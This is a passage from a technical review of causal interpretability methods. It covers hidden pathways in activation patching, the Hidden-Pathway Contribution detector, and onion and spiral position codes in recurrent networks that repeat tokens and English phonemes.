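Divergence is harmless to a claim about the network's output if the later layers ignore it. Let $\psi$ be everything the network computes after the patched site, and $X$ a set of states. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}$$

Adding any $v$ from this set is equivalent to adding zero, as far as the output is concerned.

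Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the network does use. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate $b$, and $b$ is usually near 1 when another variable is low and near 3 when that variable is high. Copying $b = 1$ into a state where the other variable is high creates a new combination, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

Divergence is pernicious when it misleads us about the mechanism, typically by activating a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They construct a small example in which a state $h$ with four activations feeds three ReLU units:

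$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns a state to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The edit adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activations | Units | Sum |
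|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit moves both B states into class A, as intended. But for B1 it does so through the third unit, which none of the four natural states activates. For B2 it does so through the first unit, which A1 also activates.

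Grant and colleagues check their diagnosis by projecting the edited state onto the region between the two A states. The sum then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both edited states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, which the network doesn't assign to class A. The edit to B2 therefore fails this check too, even though it used a unit that is normally active for class A. The check assumes that points between natural states are also natural, which is itself a linear assumption and is false in this network.

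A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. With natural states, the network chooses C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but the edited B1 lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tests the edit only at low context values will see only the predicted answer and miss this change.

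Whether such a pathway is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues distinguish in their conference slides between finding "a" computational pathway that does something and finding "the" pathway that does it. The edit makes this network answer "A" through the third unit, so it supports the weaker claim that the researcher has found "a" pathway.

### Training patches to stay near natural states

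DAS normally learns from the output alone. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which rewards the patched state for resembling natural ones. If a patch should produce a state with value $u$ for one variable and $w$ for another, they average natural states that have exactly those values and call the result $h_{CL}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

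where $\hat{h}$ is the patched state. Training minimises this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus the usual DAS loss.

On the Llama-based model, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy with a small weight on the CL loss, while the earth mover's distance fell. The dataset had few exact matches, so Grant and colleagues had to generate inputs that produced them.

They also tried a version that acts only on the learned causal dimensions, in a small classifier with ten classes. When they used it without the ordinary DAS loss, it reduced the distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA from 0.997 to 0.9988. It also did better when they trained the alignment on tightly spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, the distance on the training classes explained 73 percent of the variance in accuracy on the new ones. The runs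 used three different losses, so part of that correlation may come from another effect of the loss.

Keeping patched states closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The target can also be wrong when natural states form a curved or scattered set. In the ReLU network, for example, a patch that exactly matched the average class-A state would not produce class A.

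### Distance checks in current use

Some researchers now report how unusual their patched states are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that three kinds of edit to Gemma 3 produced states with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. The paper describes both ranges as well within natural variation, but the natural states mostly had similarities of 0.997 to 1 with each other, so a value above 0.99 could still be unusual. The states moved by similar amounts at several positions, yet the output depended on the edit at only one. This is good evidence against general disruption, though it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway at that position.

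*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, automates a distance check. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the natural states. The library flags any state with $D > 2$, then labels it "harmless" if the patch's effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output and "pernicious" otherwise.

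The squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ averages about one per dimension over the states used to fit it, so a typical natural state with 4,096 activations has $D$ near 64. Unless the library rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 will flag nearly every natural state. We also can't use effect size to tell whether the mechanism is spurious, because a patch that correctly isolates an important variable should have a large effect.

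### Planting pathways to get the right answers

To measure how well such checks work, researchers need to know which patches succeeded through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solves this problem by adding hidden pathways to trained models. Liu and Chen used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on subject–verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that".

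Each planted unit responds to a direction $u$ in the input to a later feed-forward block, $\tilde{x}$, at the last token:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{prompts}} u^\top \tilde{x} + \delta$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so the planted units output 0 on every benchmark prompt and don't change the model's behaviour there. An edit can still activate them. For example, if the largest benchmark value is 3.0 and the threshold is 3.2, an edit that pushes the value to 4.2 makes the unit output 1.

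Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half responded to directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an edit could activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half responded to directions along which natural states barely vary. Their output reached the answer in one of four ways:

- "Silent" pathways write directly towards an answer or a random token.
- "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
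- "Distributed" pathways spread the drive over 64 existing neurons.
- "In-range" pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

They ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and again with them off, and counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the source's answer only when the pathways were on. This gives each intervention an exact label without any judgement about what the model "really" computes.

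The full study covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and several kinds of DAS. Liu and Chen scaled many of the edits, some to several times their normal size, so the study included stronger edits than a typical patching study would use.

### Why distance at the patched site fails

Each detector was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

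One distance measured how far the patched state was from the nearest natural state. Another, the local PCA distance, measured how far it was from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. On the agreement task, neither distance scored above 0.62 for any model.

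Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. The wide range of edit strengths probably contributes to this pattern, so distance measures might not perform below chance in a study that used only unscaled patches. There would still be no reason to expect them to work, since distance at the site can't distinguish a change that later layers ignore from one that activates a hidden pathway.

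The distances do better when failed interventions are included, with AUROCs of up to 0.84 for the nearest-neighbour distance. But they fail to show whether a successful patch worked for the right reason, which is what a researcher who already has one needs to know.

Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues propose a test for harmlessness that takes the part of the patched state that lies off the local flat surface, adds it to other natural states, and measures the largest change in output. This test measures effects beyond the patched site, but it was also inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87.

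### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), removes unusual activity in later layers and measures how much of the answer disappears. It requires natural prompts but no labels for the interventions:

1. For every feed-forward neuron in the layers after the patched site, record the natural range of its activation at the last token. Do this separately for each answer, and use the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles as the limits.
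2. Apply the patch, and record the model's answer and the logit difference between the two answers, LD.
3. Apply the patch again while clamping every such neuron to its range for that answer. A neuron above its range goes to the upper limit, and one below goes to the lower limit. Clamp the layers in order, so that each receives input from already clamped layers.
4. Call the new logit difference $\text{LD}_{\text{clamp}}$ and compute

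$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamp}})\right)}{\text{median}_x\,|\text{LD}(x)|}$$

The denominator of HPC is the typical size of the logit difference on unpatched prompts. If a patch gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical size is 3, then HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. An HPC of 1 means that clamping reduces the logit difference by as much as its typical size without patching.

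The same clamping distinguishes the two edits in the ReLU network. In natural class-A states, the first unit ranges from 0 to 0.25, the second ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the third is always 0. Clamping the edited B1 to these ranges sets its third unit to 0 and removes the whole score. Every unit of the edited B2 is already in range, so clamping doesn't change it.

The detector can also fail in that network. Clamping each unit separately would miss the state (0.25, 0.5, 0), because each value is within range even though no natural state activates the first two units together. Liu and Chen therefore tested a variant that first projects each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer.

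The table gives the AUROCs among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of range.

| Model and task | Local PCA distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with local projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
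| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are partly a result of how the pathways are labeled. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same as switching off the pathway, as is done to obtain the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the informative test. Local projection helps with in-range pathways in most cases, but for Qwen on pronouns no detector was reliably better than chance.

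The exact figures in the table can also change with the way results are combined and the hardware used. Each figure is an average over configurations. When Liu and Chen instead pooled GPT-2's pronoun interventions across configurations, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. Rerunning one configuration on a different graphics card reduced its HPC score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. HPC still outperformed local PCA distance for every model, task and random seed they compared.

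### DAS finds the planted pathways

The benchmark also tests whether DAS uses a hidden pathway when one is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained visible pathways, then counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
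| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, DAS mostly found the planted pathway instead of the model's own. It used in-range pathways much less, with shares of 6 to 25 percent. The planted units were designed to have a large effect. Pushing one a natural standard deviation past its threshold changed the logit difference by about 3. These results show that training DAS on the output doesn't steer it away from a convenient hidden pathway, but they don't measure how often trained models contain one.

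Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the site's 32 largest principal components or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If these directions contained the genuine signal, DAS should have failed. On pronouns with visible pathways, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 percent of cases, and the pathways supplied most of the logit difference in at least 76 percent of those successes. On agreement in the Pythia models, the pathways supplied most of the logit difference in only 20 to 51 percent of successes, probably because part of the genuine signal lies outside the excluded directions.

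In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers largely stopped ordinary DAS from relying on planted pathways. On pronouns with visible pathways, the share of DAS's successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent, while its success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty helped less when DAS couldn't use the excluded directions. DAS then succeeded less often, and 92 to 100 percent of its remaining successes still depended mainly on planted pathways.

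This approach resembles the CL loss but measures divergence after the patched site instead of at it. That seems the better place to measure, since later activity determines whether the network uses an unusual route.

### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen looked for successful patches with an HPC above 1 in unmodified models, on tasks that now included indirect object identification. For whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches exceeded this threshold on any model and task.

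Success outside the main directions wasn't suspicious in itself. When DAS in Pythia-6.9B avoided only the largest principal component and the previously learned direction, it succeeded in 24 to 33 percent of cases. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, probably because the genuine signal occupies more directions than the experiment excluded.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successful patches on agreement had an HPC above 1 with one component excluded, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. All of them were patches to the last token at layer 20. Whole-state patches there produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The suspicious patches involved neurons that are active on natural inputs, but the patches pushed them out of range. Liu and Chen call these patches candidates, because they have no planted pathway to switch off and so can't confirm that the mechanism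 is wrong.

The local PCA distance of these patches was also 2.5 to 7 times as large as that of whole-state patches at the same site. A large distance can therefore accompany a suspicious result, even though distance did not identify wrong-mechanism successes in the benchmark.

### Interpreting a pass or a fail

To test how informative a low HPC is, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. A pass is therefore good evidence that the patched answer doesn't depend heavily on individual feed-forward neurons outside their natural ranges, but almost no evidence against an unnatural combination of individually ordinary values.

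HPC clamps feed-forward neurons at the last token only, so a patch can also pass if it works through attention or other positions. This is a serious gap for DAS, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention accounted for much of its excess effect inside the network. Liu and Chen also checked only every second layer in the two largest models. Since the threshold of 1 corresponds to a full natural margin, a patch can depend partly on unusual activity and still pass.

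Passing the test supports free recombination within those limits, but it doesn't test whether the encoding is linear. Patching a subspace can produce ordinary activity in later layers even if the subspace contains only part of a variable or a mixture of several.

If a patch fails this check, the answer depends on activity outside the range observed in natural runs with the same answer. Researchers shouldn't count such a patch as evidence about the network's own mechanism until they have looked at which neurons are responsible. The activity of those neurons may be less unusual than it seems, because Liu and Chen measured the ranges on the same templated sentences that they patched, and a value absent from those sentences might be common in other text. Clamping can also make other components compensate, which distorts the estimate of how much the answer depended on the clamped neurons.

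A failed test doesn't undermine a claim that the patch controls the output. If the goal is only to make the model choose a plural verb, a patch that works by an unusual route may be enough, but it would need testing in many contexts because it could make dormant changes like the one in the ReLU network.

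## Testing linear subspaces in recurrent models of token and phoneme sequences

A subspace patch can fail because the network doesn't store the variable in a linear subspace. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and store information about earlier items in a hidden state that they update at each step.

### An arrow that stores two variables

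Suppose a state has two activations, so we can draw it as an arrow from the origin. The arrow's angle carries a token's identity, and its length carries the token's position in the sequence. The base state is (2, 0) and the source state is (0, 1). To change the identity without changing the position, we need the state with the source's angle and the base's length, which is (0, 2).

A patch along a single direction always produces a state on the circle whose diameter joins the base to the source. Here the circle is centred at (1, 0.5) with a radius of 1.12. The state we want is 1.80 from the centre, so no single-direction patch can produce it. Patching both dimensions also fails, because it copies the source's length along with its angle.

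The same limit applies in any number of dimensions. The part of $h_s - h_b$ that a patch copies is perpendicular to the part it leaves out, so the patched state lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the base to the source. A subspace patch can therefore produce a wanted state $h^*$ only if

$$(h^* - h_b)^\top (h_s - h^*) = 0$$

The change we want must be perpendicular to the change we don't want. In the example, these changes are (−2, 2) and (0, −1). Their dot product is −2, so they are not perpendicular.

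A patch that misses the exact state may still work, because later computation can tolerate some error. Patching along (−1, 1)/√2 gives (0.5, 1.5), an arrow of length 1.58 at 72 degrees. A network that rounds to the nearest angle (0 or 90 degrees) and the nearest length (1 or 2) would recover the correct angle and length. But suppose we swap the lengths, so that the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 2). The same patch gives (−0.5, 1.5), which also has length 1.58, but the correct length is now 1. For any patching direction, the patched arrows for these two pairs have equal length, so no single direction works for both.

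In an edit designed for this code, we subtract the old identity's direction from the new one's, multiply the difference by the length for that position, and add the result to the hidden state: (2, 0) + 2 × [(0, 1) − (1, 0)] = (0, 2).

### Repeating random tokens

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of roughly this kind in a trained gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. Each GRU they trained read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker for the start of the output, and had to output the same tokens in order. At each output step, it received its own previous output as input.

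The GRU's output depends on the input sequence only through the state after the last token. Copying that whole state transfers the entire sequence, and information can't bypass the patch through another position, as it might in a transformer. If a subspace patch fails, the choice of site therefore can't be the reason.

To test the hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace, the researchers built pairs of sequences that each contained part of a target output. For the target "b d a c", the base might be "x d y c" and the source "b k a m". Copying the subspaces for positions one and three from the source into the base should then produce the target. The researchers trained a version of DAS that also learns which position, if any, each rotated coordinate belongs to.

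They then tested a second hypothesis, that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. Such pairs are useful to a network that receives its own output as input, because it can look up the token it has just produced and output its partner. Changing one token in the middle of a sequence requires copying both pairs that contain it.

The table gives the share of test sequences that the GRU repeated correctly, followed by the accuracy of each intervention. The last row gives the result for an edit explained below. All figures are averages over five training runs.

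| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Linear subspaces work very well in the largest networks. At size 256, the single-position hypothesis fails and the pair hypothesis succeeds, so the first failure came from choosing the wrong variable, not from assuming linearity. At sizes 48 and 64, both hypotheses fail, although the networks repeat nearly every sequence.

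### The onion code

Csordás and colleagues examined the gates to find out what the smallest networks were doing. The gates control how much each activation changes when a new token arrives. In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates close sharply at different points in the sequence, which freezes different activations for different positions. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so the network writes each new token into the same activations as the last one, but at a smaller scale. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next.

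For example, suppose the tokens a, b and c each have their own axis. The first token in a sequence enters at scale 1, and each later one at 0.4 times the scale of the one before it. The sequence "b a c" then gives the state (0.4, 1, 0.16).

| Step | State (a, b, c) | Output: the largest entry | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1, 0.16) | b | 1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0, 0.16) | a | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | c | 0.16 |

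The network needs its own output as feedback to determine which token to subtract. The scale also has to shrink quickly. With a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the sequence "a b b b" would put 1 on the first axis and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18 on the second, so the network would output "b" first. Any factor below 0.5 avoids this. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network of this kind with a factor of 0.4, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

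To change "b a c" into "b c c", we add 0.4 to the third entry and subtract 0.4 from the first. Copying coordinates from another run can't do this reliably, because each coordinate is a sum of contributions from every position. If a source sequence has "c" in the second position, its third entry still depends on whether "c" also appears elsewhere.

The onion edit generalises this addition to the trained GRUs. To replace the token at position $j$, it changes the state $h$ to

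$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Here $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s_j$ sets the scale for each activation. The researchers trained the token vectors and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ while keeping the GRU frozen. On the 64-unit networks, the edit succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for pair subspaces. When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale rose by the same amount at each position, accuracy was 21 percent.

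The edit adds a vector, and tokens in the onion code also combine by addition, as Olah's linear features do. However, scaling a token's vector assigns the token to a different position instead of representing it more strongly. Reading the code is the nonlinear step, since no linear subspace separates the second token from the others.

### What a failed DAS run can and cannot establish

A failed DAS run on its own is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. The result at size 256 shows that the variable may be wrong. The optimiser may also have missed a subspace that exists, or the state may be too small for the method to work.

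To check for these last two problems, Csordás and colleagues trained further GRUs that received no feedback while repeating. Such a network can't use an onion code, because without feedback it can't determine which layer to peel. At size 64, these networks repeated the sequences perfectly, and pair subspaces reached 95 percent accuracy. So a state of that size can hold a linear code that solves the task, and the method can find its subspaces. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 activations, but this shortage alone didn't force the networks to use an onion code.

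DAS can also fail on a code that is linear but has skewed axes. Suppose a state is $a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8)$. The base has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives (0.6, 0.8), and the source has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives (1, 0). Copying only $a$ should give (1.6, 0.8). But every patched state lies on a circle of radius 0.45, and this point is 0.89 from its centre. So no rotation lets us swap one variable without disturbing the other, even though a linear probe could read either perfectly. If we patch along the direction that reads $a$, for example, $a$ becomes 1 but $b$ drops from 1 to 0.4.

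Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, may have encountered this problem in GRUs that count. These networks received a series of identical tokens and then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of tokens. One candidate program kept a single count that went up before the trigger and down after it. Another kept two increasing counts and stopped when they were equal. When the networks used the same token before and after the trigger, ordinary DAS did poorly on both programs. It reached only 58 percent on a further program that the researchers wrote to match the states more closely.

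Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with an invertible linear map whose axes need not be perpendicular. Accuracy rose above 95 percent, so the original failure was not evidence that the variables required a nonlinear map. But accuracy also exceeded 95 percent for both candidate programs. The single count is the difference between the two counts, so a map with non-perpendicular axes can construct either set of variables from the same state. Successful interventions with this map are therefore much less useful for identifying the program.

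Skewed axes can't explain the results for the small GRUs that repeat tokens. If each position had its own linear code, skewed or not, a linear probe should decode it. In GRUs of size 64, Csordás and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the whole sequence only 1 percent of the time. A nonlinear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered it 4 percent of the time. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time, with a learned scale for each position, recovered it 97 percent of the time.

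Failed DAS runs have many possible explanations, and each control rules out only one of them. A successful edit based on a specific alternative code is more informative because the code specifies what to add to the state for any token at any position, a prediction that could easily have been wrong.

The onion edit's success is not enough to show a nonlinear code either, because the edit also works 94 percent of the time in the 1,024-unit networks, which have a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because it has a different scale for every activation, and those scales can imitate gates that close at different times. The case for a nonlinear code in the small networks depends on three results together: subspace interventions fail there, the onion edit succeeds, and the same DAS method works on similar networks without feedback.

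The two interventions also use different information. A subspace patch has to get the new token from the source's state, whereas the onion edit is given the position and both tokens as labels. The onion edit's success therefore shows that the researchers know how to write a token into the state. Evidence that they can also read a token from the state comes from the peeling probe, which uses only the state.

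The onion code appeared only in small networks. It suits tasks that use items in order, but it couldn't serve as a general memory for retrieving any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could arise in transformers, since large models have to fit many features into a limited state, but they didn't test this. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, call the onion code "patently non-linear" but say that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

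### Repeating English words

Each item in language limits what can follow, unlike in sequences of random tokens. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the onion code on a network that repeats English words. The network comes from *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025). It is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose state consists of a hidden state and a cell state, here with 128 activations each. The encoder reads a word and passes its final state to the decoder, which spells the word out again.

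This network's input is a list of symbols for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, rather than audio, so "plant" is five symbols. Dager and colleagues trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words. It learned to repeat all of them, and it also repeated 97.25 percent of a set of pseudowords, which are invented words that resemble English. Momeni and colleagues studied only this trained network, so their results don't show how common its code is.

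They first measured what each phoneme adds to the state by subtracting the state just before the phoneme from the state just after it. This change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank through the word, as the onion account predicts. In untrained networks its size stayed flat across the word, so the decline came from training.

The direction of the change fit the onion code less well. Under a pure onion code, a phoneme would add a vector in the same direction at every position, but the directions for the same phoneme were similar at neighbouring positions and close to perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues proposed that a shrinking scale and a rotation together encode position, and called this the spiral hypothesis. The measurements alone couldn't confirm it, because the surrounding phonemes might also change the direction.

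### Comparing the edits

To test the hypothesis, they replaced one phoneme in the encoder's final state and checked whether the decoder produced exactly the intended word. The edit has the same form as before:

$$z' = z + \phi(p) \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state and cell state joined together, $x_{\text{new}}$ and $x_{\text{old}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes, and $\phi(p)$ is a vector of scales for position $p$. The hypotheses differ in the shape they allow for $\phi(p)$:

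- The onion function is the one that Csordás and colleagues used, an exponential term plus a linear one, with 1,024 parameters.
- The decay function drops the linear term and forces every scale to shrink steadily towards a baseline. It has 768 parameters.
- The spiral function starts from the decay function, groups the scales into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle that grows in proportion to $p$. It has 896 parameters.

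The linear alternative was the version of DAS that Csordás and colleagues used, with subspaces for single positions or pairs of neighbouring positions. To turn "plant" into "plint", for example, single-position DAS might copy the third position from "crisp". Two-position DAS needs a source that also shares the neighbouring phonemes, such as "flinch".

The sequences in each test pair differed in one phoneme. In the main tests, one was a real word and the other was that word with a phoneme replaced at random. The researchers first confirmed that the unedited network repeated both sequences correctly, then ran the edit in both directions. A separate test used pairs of real words.

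| Edit | Real word to pseudoword | Pseudoword to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, single positions | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| DAS, two positions | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

The first two columns are averages over four cross-validation runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.016. The last column comes from single runs.

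Momeni and colleagues conclude that positions don't have separate subspaces in this network. DAS's low scores and the additive edits' high scores make this plausible, and the gap is too large to come from the choice of scaling function. Training the phoneme vectors doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers fixed those vectors at the average change each phoneme makes to the state, the onion edit still reached 0.57 on pseudowords and the spiral edit 0.62.

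The case is still weaker than the one for the small GRUs. DAS succeeded on more than half of the pairs of real words, which would be unlikely if the code had no linear structure at all. The decoder may have helped by turning a slightly wrong state into the nearest word it had learned, but part of the code could also be linear. The DAS baseline uses a rotation, so it doesn't rule out skewed axes. Some failures may also come from source sequences that the encoder never stored properly, because these sequences are random apart from the phonemes that the edit needs, and only the bases and targets were checked to see whether the network could repeat them.

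### Is the rotation real?

The spiral and onion edits perform similarly for the first few phonemes, but the onion edit gets much worse from the fourth position on, where the spiral edit has most of its advantage. A shrinking scale leaves little difference between late positions, so a second signal is most useful there.

The spiral function has fewer parameters than the onion function, so it doesn't win by having more freedom. Momeni and colleagues also added the rotation to each scaling function in turn:

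| Scaling function | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Onion | 0.65 | 0.62 |

They take this as evidence that the network combines rotation with a steadily shrinking scale. The improvement in the top row supports this interpretation. The decline in the bottom row is harder to interpret, because the rotated version is identical to the plain onion function when every rotation angle is zero. The rotated version must therefore have been harder to train or more prone to overfitting, and we can learn little about the network's code from either.

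Another function let $\phi(p)$ vary within a plane, with no rule linking one position to the next. It had fewer parameters than the spiral function but scored nearly as well in the same comparison, 0.723 against 0.729. A purely linear function did as well as the decay and onion functions, with 0.658 against 0.651 and 0.650. These results support the view that position needs more than one shared scale, but they don't single out a steady rotation or an exponential decay. A less constrained function, which could vary within eight dimensions and reached 0.780, also learned scales that rotated with position, which is better evidence for rotation.

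The size of the advantage also depends on the set-up. Initializing the phoneme vectors with the network's own input vectors before training them raised the spiral edit's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81, about as much as the rotation did.

The edit also differs from the hypothesis. In the paper's equations, the rotation acts on the scales, not on the phoneme vectors they multiply. Suppose two scales are (1, 1) and a quarter turn changes them to (−1, 1). A phoneme difference of (1, 1) then becomes (−1, 1), which is a quarter turn, but a difference of (0, 1) doesn't change at all. The direction the edit writes varies with position, but different phonemes turn by different amounts. The results are therefore more direct evidence that the scales rise and fall with position, and even change sign, than that each phoneme's direction rotates.

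### Edits that produce impossible words

Replacing a phoneme at random often gives a sequence that no English word could contain. To measure how much this matters, Momeni and colleagues removed such targets and retrained the spiral edit.

| Targets included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.722 |
| Only consonant–vowel patterns found in training words | 0.743 |
| Only pairs of phonemes found in training words | 0.772 |
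| Only triples of phonemes found in training words | 0.866 |

The unedited network repeats all these targets correctly, so it can represent and produce the unusual ones. The edit is just less likely to reach a state that works for them. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the statistics of English shape the code for position. Alternatively, the decoder may tolerate small errors in the state for familiar sequences but not for unusual ones. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

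The edit adds the same vector for a given position and pair of phonemes, whatever the rest of the word is. Either way, if phonemes and their contexts could be recombined freely, accuracy wouldn't depend on how well the new phoneme fits its neighbours. The experiments on GRUs couldn't have shown this effect, because they used random tokens, which have no rules about which tokens can appear together. On natural sequences, a low score for an edit can be due to unusual targets or to a wrong theory of the code.

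The paper also analyses recordings from electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next got smaller later in the word. This evidence is correlational and doesn't test the rotation.

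## Testing straight edits against curved ones in pretrained language models

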